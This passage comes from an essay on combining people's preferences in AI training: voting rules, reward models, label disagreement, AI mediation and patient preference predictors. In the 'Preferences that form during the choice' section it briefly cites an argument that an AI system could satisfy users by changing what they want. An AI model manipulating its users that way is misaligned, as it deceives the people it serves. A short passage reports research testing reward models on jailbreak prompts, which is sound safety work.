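An editor could defend choosing Y because no reader ranks it last, while 40 rank X last. Borda count tends to favour options that most people find acceptable, which may be what a magazine wants, though critics object that it rewards blandness over work that people love or hate. But the editor may not know that anyone has made this choice. Many developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict, and according to Halpern and colleagues this produces a different voting rule, the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they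 win. X wins two, so it comes first. *Differential Voting* (2026) similarly finds that different training penalties correspond to different classical voting rules. An engineer who changes the penalty for technical reasons may therefore change which readers' preferences prevail.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

In the example, a majority preferred X to each of the other stories, but sometimes no story has such support. Suppose a third of readers rank the stories X, Y, Z, another third Y, Z, X, and the rest Z, X, Y. Two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. This is called a *Condorcet cycle*. Each reader's ranking is consistent, so asking readers to read more carefully wouldn't remove the cycle.

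A reward model trained on these readers would give all three stories the same score and predict even odds in every comparison. A developer who saw those predictions might think the readers were indifferent or careless, even though each had a firm view. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a result by Liu and colleagues that, for preferences in general, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of judges grows. Real groups may avoid cycles, since people who largely agree don't produce them, however many there are.

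Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. With three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can meet all of these conditions, whatever rankings people hold:

- The group's ranking is complete and contains no cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks higher.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
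- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Majority voting fails the first condition when there is a cycle, and Borda count fails the third, as the effect of Z showed. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) cautions that the theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models, which fit continuous scores to probabilistic choices. Gârbacea argues that the theorem's lesson still holds for them, because no way of combining different preferences is neutral between values.

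Reward models can even fail the second condition, by ranking one answer below another that every judge likes less. Halpern and colleagues report that Ge and others proved this for models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Such a model has to use the same weights for every comparison, and the weights that fit the data best overall can get some comparisons wrong, even ones on which every judge agrees.

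Arrow's theorem doesn't make every group decision arbitrary. Duncan Black had shown that cycles can't arise when everyone has a favourite point on a line and likes other points less the further away they are. The students who disagreed about the size of an income floor were probably close to this situation, so a majority vote would have picked the middle view. The theorem also assumes that rankings are the only information available. If someone could measure how much each option mattered to each person on a common scale, adding up the amounts would avoid the problem, but people would have to agree that this was fair.

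### What comparisons don't record

A comparison shows which option someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains an AI assistant to advise students on college admissions, using feedback from its mostly well-off customers. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college. The researchers proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They add that following the most intense preferences would also be dangerous, since the people who feel most strongly aren't always right.

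How much can this missing information cost? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured it with a quantity called *distortion*:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of what the method chooses

Distortion measures how much of the possible benefit a method can lose in the worst case over all possible groups of users, with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 means the method loses nothing, and a distortion of 3 means it might deliver only a third of the possible benefit. In the model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and chooses between two options with a probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula. A parameter β sets how reliably users choose the option they value more. At β = 5, a user who values two options at 1 and 0 picks the first 99% of the time, while a user who values them at 0.1 and 0 picks the first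 62% of the time.

A small example shows how the loss arises. Suppose β is 5, a fifth of users value option A at 1 and every other option at 0, and the rest value A at 0 and every other option at 0.1. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, so A wins almost exactly half its comparisons, as does every other option. Yet A's average utility is 0.2, while each alternative's is 0.08. If each user makes only one comparison, nothing in the data distinguishes A from the rest, and with many options a method will probably fail to choose it.

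*Nash learning* is an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It doesn't use a reward model's scores, and instead looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat more than half the time.

| Method | Distortion if the model can change freely | Distortion if it must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least β/2 | at least β/2 |
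| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF | between β and a multiple of β² | can grow exponentially with β, or without limit |

At β = 5, the exact formulas imply that no method can guarantee more than 39% of the best average utility, and that RLHF guarantees at least 16% if the model can change freely. RLHF does worst when the pairs that people compared differ greatly from what the model is likely to write, or when developers sample pairs unevenly. These percentages are for worst cases, and an ordinary group of users may lose far less.

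Distortion also measures only average utility. Harsanyi would have accepted that standard and Rawls would have rejected it, so even a method with a distortion of 1 would not settle their disagreement.

Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly divided one. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough, and they also let developers optimise for whichever standard of welfare they choose. Developers can then see the conflict, but they still have to choose the standard.

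### Disagreement that pooled labels hide

Two studies from 2026 looked for disagreement that disappears when researchers combine people's answers.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 20 Malaysians AI answers to questions drawn from local online debates. Each question had three answers, and three participants marked each answer acceptable or not. On 85 of 107 questions (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more judges. A system that kept only the most popular answer would discard the other acceptable ones. Their example is the question of when Malaysia became independent, which can be answered with 1957, for the Federation of Malaya, or 1963, for the formation of Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore.

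Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of questions would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The 79% therefore shows that people were willing to accept several answers, but not that the answers reflected different outlooks. Participants' written reasons are better evidence of different outlooks. Two acceptable answers also needn't conflict, since a model can give both dates.

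In hate speech, the labels do conflict, because a moderator can't both remove a post and leave it up. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts that three people each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The labellers disagreed on almost half of the posts used for training. Of 950 disputed test posts, 42.6% were disputed only over whether they were hateful or offensive. A model trained on majority labels was right on 80% of the posts labellers agreed about and 58% of the disputed ones.

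The labellers had also highlighted the words that supported their choice. In more than half of the cases where two labellers disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, at least half of the words that either had highlighted were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. This makes careless reading a poor explanation for the disagreement, though with only three labellers per post the researchers can't rule out noise.

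Training on the full split of votes didn't improve accuracy on disputed posts. Giving the model a separate output for each labeller lowered it to 55%, though it also made the model less confident when it was wrong about posts on the boundary. These results are weaker evidence against the remedies than they seem, because the researchers averaged the separate outputs into one verdict and scored it against the majority label. A model that had learned the minority's view perfectly would have got no credit for it.

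Predicting each person's labels gives better evidence that people differ systematically. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for moral themes such as care, fairness and loyalty. A standard model that didn't know who had supplied each label predicted individual labels with an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of 62.6 out of 100. When the model could learn each annotator's habits, the score rose to 72.8. Random slips are unpredictable, so they can't explain the improvement. The habits might still include misunderstandings of the instructions as well as differences in values.

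Some disagreement is noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that less consistent annotators also rated content as less harmful, and in the kidney studies some people reversed their earlier choices. A method that treats every odd answer as a value worth protecting would also be wrong.

### Keeping more than one score

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that a reward model should predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. An answer that everyone finds mediocre and one that half the judges love and the other half hate might have the same average score, but the second would have a much wider range.

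They tested the idea on data in which some raters had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward models were trained without information about which instruction each rater had followed. The researchers then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful, and checked how often each model scored the harmful answer above the safe one. An ordinary model trained on the combined data did so for 25% of the prompts. The researchers' model did so for 13% when they used the low end of the range of scores it predicted for each answer, and it was almost as good at recognising helpful answers to harmless questions (66% against 68%).

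This keeps the conflict between helpfulness and safety visible. Judging an answer by the bottom of its range of scores then resolves the conflict, because failing either standard is nearly enough to reject the answer. That rule is sensible for instructions on making weapons, but applied to fiction it would reject any story that a few readers hated.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that keeps the judges separate. Its model learns to predict how each person in a data set would label a new case. The user specifies a jury by allocating seats to people with particular characteristics. For example, a moderator could reserve half the seats for members of the group that a post attacks. The system fills the seats at random from people who qualify, predicts their verdicts and averages them. It repeats this with other jurors and reports the median of the averages.

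The conflict moves from what the verdict should be to who should sit on the jury. That is an improvement, because people can see and argue about the jury's makeup, whereas they don't notice a voting rule built into a training penalty. But someone still has to choose the jurors, and people who disagree about where offence becomes hatred will probably disagree about that choice too.

Personalised models give each user a separate standard. Gârbacea argues that a model trained on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. If one person wants a short definition and another wants a long explanation with examples, personalisation removes the conflict, because each can get the answer they want without the other losing anything. The same is true of many choices about what to read.

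Personalisation can't remove a value conflict when one decision binds everyone. Two people can't each have their preferred tax system, and a bank that used a different idea of fairness for each applicant would have no consistent policy. Personalisation may also reinforce what users already believe or make them easier to manipulate, so Gârbacea proposes limits that apply to all users, which people with different values would have to agree on.

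### Letting models of people vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, applied voting to a decision that binds everyone: whom a self-driving car should spare if its brakes fail. They used 18 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that presents such dilemmas. The system works in four steps:

1. Ask each person to compare pairs of outcomes, which differ in features such as the number and age of the victims.
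2. Fit a model of each person's preferences, with a weight for every feature.
3. Average the individual models into one summary model.
4. When a dilemma arises, use the summary model to work out how the population would rank the outcomes, and apply a voting rule.

The researchers proved that with their type of summary model, all the common voting rules pick the same outcome. This seems to avoid the difficulty with X, Y and Z, but it does so at the third step, because the model gives each outcome one average score and treats differences between people as random variation around it. The model can't represent a population of two camps with opposite rankings, so it leaves out the kind of conflict that could lead the rules to pick different outcomes.

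Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how averaging affects a minority. Their simplified model has two groups, and everyone within a group has the same weights. In this model, the more the groups differ, the smaller the share of disagreements in which the minority gets its way. For a minority of 30%, a proportional share would be 30%. Their formula gives it about 26% if the groups agree on half of all possible pairs, and about 13% if they agree on only a sixth.

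People could also exaggerate their views to pull the average towards them. The majority has enough weight to cancel out whatever the minority reports, so the majority wins every disputed case in any stable outcome. An alternative is to pick a person at random for each decision and follow that person's preferences. This gives the minority a proportional share of the decisions and gives nobody a reason to lie, but a car might then follow a view that almost everyone finds appalling.

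Randomising between the options themselves is less extreme. In the Condorcet cycle, Nash learning would show each of the three stories a third of the time, so each camp would sometimes get its favourite. People deciding who should get a kidney sometimes chose to toss a coin, perhaps for a similar reason. A lottery gives each patient a chance without anyone having to say that the losing claim was weaker.

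### The Habermas Machine

All these methods take people's views as they are, but deliberation can change those views. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine and tested it with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Small groups, usually of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

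Each group member wrote a private opinion. One language model drafted possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used a voting rule to combine the predicted rankings and choose its best drafts. Members then ranked those drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system produced revised statements for another vote.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of comparisons. The mediators had some training and a bonus for writing the preferred statement, but they weren't professionals. More importantly, opinions moved. Agreement, measured as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue, grew by about eight points. When one person in a group of five switches to the majority side, the gap grows by 40 points, so the average change is equivalent to about one such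 switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't increase in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions.

The statements reflected the minority's opinions. Minority members made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it, with the majority growing in 29% to 32% of the divided discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%.

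This is the only method here that reduced the conflict itself, but only for some people on some issues. Most groups were still not unanimous. In a citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the population, support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, a form of "settled disagreement", rather than because they have come to agree with it. The system also can't check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

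The machine still depends on a voting rule. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* describes an earlier version that could either weigh everyone equally or consider only the most dissatisfied person, much like the choice between Harsanyi and Rawls. The essay treats the rule as a setting that designers can adjust, for instance to amplify minorities. It also warns that the predicted rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, in which case the machine would misrepresent their votes.

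### Fair procedures and what they leave over

A defender of pooled preferences can reply that this standard is too demanding. People have always disagreed about justice, and they still need roads, courts and taxes. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that majority decision respects people because it gives each person's view equal weight without requiring anyone to pretend the disagreement is gone. On this view, a fair procedure is the most that politics can offer. The losers accept the result because the procedure was fair, and they can try again at the next election. By the same reasoning, a learned model that combines everyone's views fairly would be enough.

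Much of this is right. A decision that the parties accept is often the best available, and Arrow's theorem doesn't justify refusing to decide. But the reply supports procedures that people know about and can challenge. The readers who compared X, Y and Z didn't know they were voting, and nobody told them that adding a weaker draft of Y could change the result. Koster and colleagues' players at least tried two rules and voted on which to keep. When developers fit one score to anonymous comparisons, the people whose views they combine usually can't do either.

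Even if the procedure is public and everyone accepts it, the conflict could outlast the decision, for a reason Bernard Williams gave in *Ethical Consistency* (1965). He compared conflicts between beliefs with conflicts between desires. Someone who finds that two beliefs contradict each other, and decides that one is false, has nothing left to regret about giving it up. Someone who wants two incompatible things and chooses one may still want the other. Williams thought moral conflicts were more like conflicts between desires. His example was Agamemnon, who sacrifices his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail. Even if Agamemnon is convinced that he acted for the best, what he owed his daughter still matters, though something else outweighed it. Philosophers call what is left over a *moral remainder*.

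R. M. Hare explained the regret in a way that assumes less. He argued that parents do well to raise children who feel bad about breaking promises, and that the feeling persists even in the rare case where breaking one is right. On this account, regret is a sign of a good upbringing and doesn't show that the overridden obligation still has any claim on the person.

The example of the two kidney patients suggests a test that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. If a second suitable kidney arrives the next day, the patient who was passed over has a claim to it, and the hospital owes that patient an explanation if it goes to someone else. If tests had shown that the patient never needed a transplant, the patient would have no claim and the hospital would have nothing to explain. The original decision could be the same in both cases, and a model could have predicted it equally well. The hospital's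 later obligations differ because the patient had a valid claim to the first kidney only if they needed a transplant.

The same test applies to groups. If a court can't satisfy every condition of fairness and a fair vote decides which one to breach, the court still has obligations to the harmless people it detains. It may owe them compensation, or a promise to review the rule when better evidence becomes available. A minority can also lose a vote because its claim was bad, as when a group demands the right to exclude its neighbours. The vote count doesn't distinguish that case from a good claim that lost, so someone has to examine the reasons.

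People need a record of a remainder to act on it. A score of 1.55 for Y and 1.24 for X doesn't show that 60 readers preferred X, or why they did. Someone can recover the count from a data set that keeps each reader's choices, and written reasons may explain the preference. Developers lose both the count and the reasons if they store only the majority's verdict on each pair.

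## Whether a perfect predictor could replace the human judge

Every preference model described so far makes mistakes, which is reason enough to keep asking people. Suppose a developer built one that could always predict the verdict correctly before an editor read a story, a jury heard a case or a patient considered an operation. Magazines, courts and hospitals could save a great deal of time by no longer asking. The question is whether anyone would lose anything if they stopped.

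Whether a perfect predictor could replace the human judge depends on what the judgement is for. A juror's verdict is evidence about an event whose facts don't depend on what the juror thinks. A perfect prediction of the verdict would be equally good evidence, with the same flaws. Goldberg's formulas were probably more accurate than the psychologists they copied because they left out some of the noise in the psychologists' judgements, which a perfect copy would reproduce. When there is an independent fact to find, a court should prefer whichever method finds it most often, even if that method works nothing like a juror.

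When a person's response is part of the standard, as with the coffee and the tea, a drinker with a perfect predictor could order the right drink without comparing the two first and would lose little. But someone has to specify which response the model should predict. A story may bore a reader at first and impress them on a second reading, and predicting both responses perfectly doesn't determine which should count.

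The judge's authority is harder to replace. Even if a pollster could predict every vote, the predicted winner would not hold office until people had voted. A surgeon who knows that a patient will agree to an operation still needs the patient's consent. Sometimes the patient can't give it, so doctors and philosophers have debated a real version of the thought experiment.

### Predicting what patients would want

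*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked the capacity to decide when an important decision arose. A relative or other *surrogate* then decides for them. In many countries the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called *substituted judgement*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the surrogate ought to follow the answer. A perfect predictor could settle the factual question, but not whether the surrogate ought to follow the answer.

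Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor* in 2014. Researchers would survey a large sample of people about the treatment they would want in various situations, and record their age, religion, education and other characteristics. A statistical model would then use an incapacitated patient's characteristics to estimate what that patient would want. Rid and Wendler suggested using the estimate as an aid to discussion, as a default that the surrogate could reject, or as a stronger default that doctors would follow unless there was a compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values.

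*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where a preference predictor might help. S, a 26-year-old woman, is in a persistent vegetative state six months after her heart stopped. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. If most similar women would refuse it, a population model might predict that she would too. Critics objected that such a prediction ignores her own values and reasons.

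Earp and colleagues therefore proposed fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own emails, health records and answers to questionnaires. If S's writing suggested that she would want the feeding to continue, the model could predict this even if most women like her would refuse. It would also estimate how strong her preference was and how involved she would want her family to be.

### How accurate families and models are

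Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient whether a prediction was right, so they usually give healthy or conscious people hypothetical cases and ask their relatives to guess their answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. According to Funer and Hempeler, surrogates were wrong in about a third of cases. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median agreement of 71% for the studies it covers.

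Surrogates correctly predict what patients want two thirds of the time, which Earp and colleagues call barely better than chance. Two thirds can be close to chance because if 65% of patients want a certain treatment, a stranger who always guesses "yes" will be right 65% of the time.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first working predictor of this kind. The predictor used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart. The researchers trained one model on demographic data, another on information likely to be in health records, and a third on richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted people's answers better than their partners did, with up to 70.6% accuracy. Surrogates in other studies had similar accuracy, so the models' advantage may be small.

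Language models have given similar results. The older model GPT-4 predicted about 70% of people's choices between treatments in Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% to 64% when the model was given ten of a person's earlier choices instead of five, but more examples helped little.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure. Fifteen people trained an AI agent to act as their proxy and then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. They agreed with the agent on 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%). However, they had told it their preferences in the same session, so the result is little evidence of whether it could predict a decision years later.

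*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for optimism partly on a study that simulated 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy on medical choices would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the study's 85% is relative to people's own consistency, so it doesn't mean that the simulations matched 85% of answers. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations would have matched only 68%.

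Changes of mind also limit a predictor's accuracy. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that were hard to predict. A real predictor that relies on old records will therefore be much less accurate than a perfect one.

### Does a correct prediction respect the patient?

Annoni (2024) argues in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* that respecting a patient's autonomy takes more than delivering the "right" treatment. One of Annoni's arguments is that if following a predicted preference respects an unconscious patient's autonomy, it should also respect a conscious patient's. A doctor could then secretly give someone a placebo on the grounds that they would probably have agreed.

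In their reply, *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) deny that this follows, because they think respect for autonomy comes in degrees. A competent patient's current choice has priority, then an advance directive (written instructions for a time when the patient can't decide), and then the patient's known or inferred values. Relying on those values still respects the patient more than relying only on what others think is best. This seems right for S, because she can't make a choice that the prediction would displace.

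In the placebo case, most people would still think the doctor should ask even if the doctor could predict with certainty that the patient would agree, so asking must do more than reveal the answer. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whom Funer and Hempeler quote, made a related point about advance directives, which they called "*performative*, not merely evidentiary". A will works the same way. A model might correctly predict that someone would leave a house to their niece, but the niece doesn't inherit it unless that person makes the will.

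*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, helps to explain why the two sides disagree. Accurate prediction promotes autonomy if autonomy means authenticity, or getting care that fits one's values, but not if it means sovereignty, or making one's own decisions. A relative's guess doesn't promote sovereignty either, so this objection isn't a reason to prefer the relative.

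Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if a patient's emails contain evidence of what they wanted, their family can read the emails. If the emails contain no such evidence, a personalised model can only predict what people in general want, while sounding like the patient. This is a good reason to show families the original evidence. The argument is less convincing when the evidence consists of many small clues in thousands of messages, which a model might combine better than a grieving relative could.

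### The right to decide

A competent adult may refuse an operation for reasons that everyone else finds poor, and predicting the refusal doesn't give a doctor the right to refuse on the patient's behalf. This is the simplest argument for continuing to ask the patient, but people can delegate the right to decide. Someone could sign a directive telling doctors to follow a predictor, and its output would then have authority because the patient had granted it. Earp and colleagues want the use of predictors to be voluntary wherever possible, which is consistent with this kind of delegation.

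In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor. The other five would not use one because they based decisions on what was best for the patient. Even with the broad support for a predictor, a common view was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. Patients seem less attached to their relatives' role. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% still prioritized family involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want.

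The argument is weaker when people judge others. A loan officer, for example, has no personal right to decide who gets credit. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate if people do better by following it than by relying on their own judgement. By that test, a model that made better lending decisions could have a stronger claim to decide than the officer. Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. That exception plausibly covers a patient's choice about their own treatment, but not an officer's decision about someone else's loan.

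### Reasons that people can contest

A bank customer who is refused a loan can challenge the reason for the refusal, for example by showing that a debt listed as the reason belongs to someone else. If the bank gives only a prediction that a human officer would have refused, the customer can't check the reason or correct it.

People who rely on the prediction also lose moral understanding. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills imagined Eleanor, who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a reliable friend told her so. Eleanor may know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. Hills held that moral understanding includes the ability to explain a conclusion and to draw the right one in similar cases. A hospital committee that used a perfect predictor to decide who should get a kidney would be in Eleanor's position, because it could identify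 the right patient but couldn't explain its decision to a patient it turned down.

Paulina Sliwa replied to arguments of this kind in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012). People often seek moral advice, and they are right to when they suspect that self-interest is distorting their own judgement. A committee member who understands the issues but always favours patients of their own age might do better to defer. The patients also care more about who gets the kidney than about whether the committee understands the reasons for the choice.

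A model could supply reasons as well. Earp and colleagues imagine one that cites an email from a patient, John, to a man whose father could not communicate after a stroke. John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in a state like that. Relatives can check the email and argue about what John meant. The reasons a model writes may not be what produced its prediction, as DeepSeek's praise for vocabulary suggested, but the same is true of people. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that shoppers comparing identical stockings tended to pick the pair on the far right, then explained their choice by its quality. The better argument for a human judge is therefore that someone must take responsibility for the reason and change the decision if that reason turns out to be false, though that person could start from a model's prediction.

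### Preferences that form during the choice

The thought experiment assumes that there is a verdict to predict before anyone asks for it. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave a reason to doubt this in *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They offered people pairs of bets such as these:

- *Safer bet*: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
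- *Riskier bet*: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets have almost the same expected value, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet but asked for a higher price to sell the riskier one. The usual explanation is that people think mainly about the chance of winning when they choose, and about the size of the prize when they set a price.

A perfect predictor would predict a person's answers to both questions about the bets, but those answers imply opposite rankings. Anyone who wants to know which bet the person "really" prefers has to decide which question to trust. The same problem arises in medicine, where the time trade-off and the standard gamble can give different weights to the same state of health.

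Slovic and others came to describe such preferences as *constructed*, meaning that people form them while answering rather than recalling them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems that influence their users, and argues that a system judged only by whether it satisfies expressed preferences could succeed by changing what people want. If a predictor tells a patient, "You will refuse", the prediction may prove accurate partly because it influenced the patient's decision.

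A defender can answer that a perfect predictor would also predict the result of careful deliberation. Many preferences, such as not wanting to be in pain, are stable anyway. But someone would still have to choose which form of deliberation to simulate, what information the person would have, and who would be with them. A patient who goes through the deliberation also has a chance to understand the decision and come to terms with it, which a simulation can't give them.

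Researchers at the National University of Singapore working on the personalised predictor have moved partly towards this view. Their *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a "patient co-pilot" that shows people the trade-offs behind each recommendation and points out tensions in their answers.

### Standards that change

In 1961 Donald Oken reported that about 90% of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. In a similar survey published in 1979, 97% preferred to tell them. A model trained on the first group's answers would have recommended not telling patients, and it could have kept doing so after doctors' preferences changed, while still matching the 1961 answers very accurately.

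Developers can retrain a model, and human institutions also preserve old standards. An advance directive may be decades old, while Earp and colleagues point out that a predictor could use information from the patient's last few weeks. Standards can also change for the worse, so a court might welcome a model that didn't follow sudden public anger.

But retraining needs new judgements, and people have to make them. The doctors of 1979 had treated patients, argued with colleagues and seen how silence affected families. If a model had made these decisions since 1961, the doctors would have had less of that experience. A perfect predictor might work out how their views would have changed if they had kept deciding, but real models learn from records, and those records will reflect new standards only if people keep making judgements.

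### The case against human judges

Actual human judges can still judge badly. People reversed some of their own choices between kidney patients within days. Surrogates also let their own values influence decisions that should reflect the patient's. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports a study in which nearly 6,000 people considered cases of an unconscious 85-year-old. Those who would want life-sustaining treatment themselves were more likely to recommend it for the patient.

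Dementia also affected their recommendations. They favoured life-sustaining treatment for 39.8% of patients with normal cognition but only 21.5% of those with dementia. Some of that gap could be reasonable, since the cases didn't describe the patient's earlier quality of life or chance of survival. But even among patients with a directive requesting the treatment, support was 18.6 percentage points lower for those with dementia, which is hard to defend as an attempt to do what the patient wanted.

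Human judgement also has drawbacks. Surrogates often suffer guilt and doubt, and some patients have no surrogate. Six of the 15 people in Sim and colleagues' study couldn't name anyone they would trust with the role. In a busy court, other defendants may wait in jail while a judge spends time on one case. A relative may never have seen anyone recover from a stroke, whereas a model could draw on the records of thousands of patients. Telling people to write better instructions hasn't solved the problem either. Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning makes treatment more likely to match patients' goals.

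Anyone who insists on a human judge should be able to say what the human adds to that particular decision, because the judge's mistakes harm other people. Most of the people interviewed about kidney allocation wanted human oversight, but a reviewer who replaces good predictions with biased guesses would make the outcome worse.

### Correcting a slip or overriding a view

A perfect predictor of a judge's actual verdicts would reproduce the judge's noise, since it would never disagree with the judge. To remove the noise and keep everything else, a model would have to predict what the judge would say after reflection. When the model and the judge disagree, it may be unclear which is mistaken.

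Suppose an editor rejects a story late at night, although a model trained on ten years of their decisions predicted that they would accept it. The magazine can show the editor the prediction and ask them to reread the story. If the editor withdraws the rejection, it was a slip. If they explain that they have grown tired of this kind of story, their view has changed, and following the prediction would override them. The model's output is the same in both cases, so only the editor's response can distinguish them.

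Earp and colleagues (2026) say that when a patient is unconscious, a predictor should aim for the treatment that best fits the patient's deeper values, even if the patient would not have chosen it. Their example is someone with a morbid fear of needles who could never agree to an injection. They think doctors shouldn't withhold intravenous drugs from that person because of the fear alone.

Predicting what a person's deeper values support, rather than what she would actually choose, can be persuasive in particular cases but is risky as a general principle. A Jehovah's Witness who loves her children and wants a long life may still refuse a blood transfusion. A model might treat the refusal as an exception to her values, when she regards it as one of the most important things about her. Aiming at deeper values also makes the model harder to test. Researchers measure accuracy by comparing predictions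 with people's stated choices, so a prediction that rightly departs from a choice counts as an error. To correct for this, researchers would need to ask people, while those people can still answer, which of their choices they would want others to disregard.

### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. It criticises the view that a system should satisfy as fully as possible the preferences of the person it serves, or the combined preferences if it serves many people. It holds that preferences come from people's values and reasons and are a poor substitute for them. It proposes that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

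For an AI surrogate, such standards might include explaining the evidence for a recommendation, admitting uncertainty and refusing to favour cheaper care. A system could predict every patient's choice correctly and still meet none of these standards. Sim and colleagues' participants also considered what role the agent should have. Some wanted it to help them work out their wishes, some wanted it to defend those wishes in a family dispute, and others would let it decide as long as a human approved the decision.

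Negotiation still depends on people's preferences. People who disagree about fairness will also disagree about what makes a good lender, and someone will have to combine their views. But people may find it easier to agree on what a role requires than on the outcome they want. For example, two patients who want opposite things at the end of life can both insist that a surrogate not lie to their families.

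Established roles can also be unjust. In 1961 many doctors thought that a good doctor hid a cancer diagnosis, and an AI system that met their standard would have deceived patients. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that patients had never agreed to this, but agreement doesn't always make a role just, because people can come to expect bad treatment.

A defender of preferences might say that the proposal changes less than it seems to, since most people would prefer a surrogate that is honest and explains itself. If "preference" means what someone would want after hearing all the relevant reasons, the two approaches may lead to the same system. But nobody can read that kind of preference directly from a record of choices. Developers would have to find out which reasons people accept, and someone would still have to judge whether a particular explanation to a particular family was honest enough.
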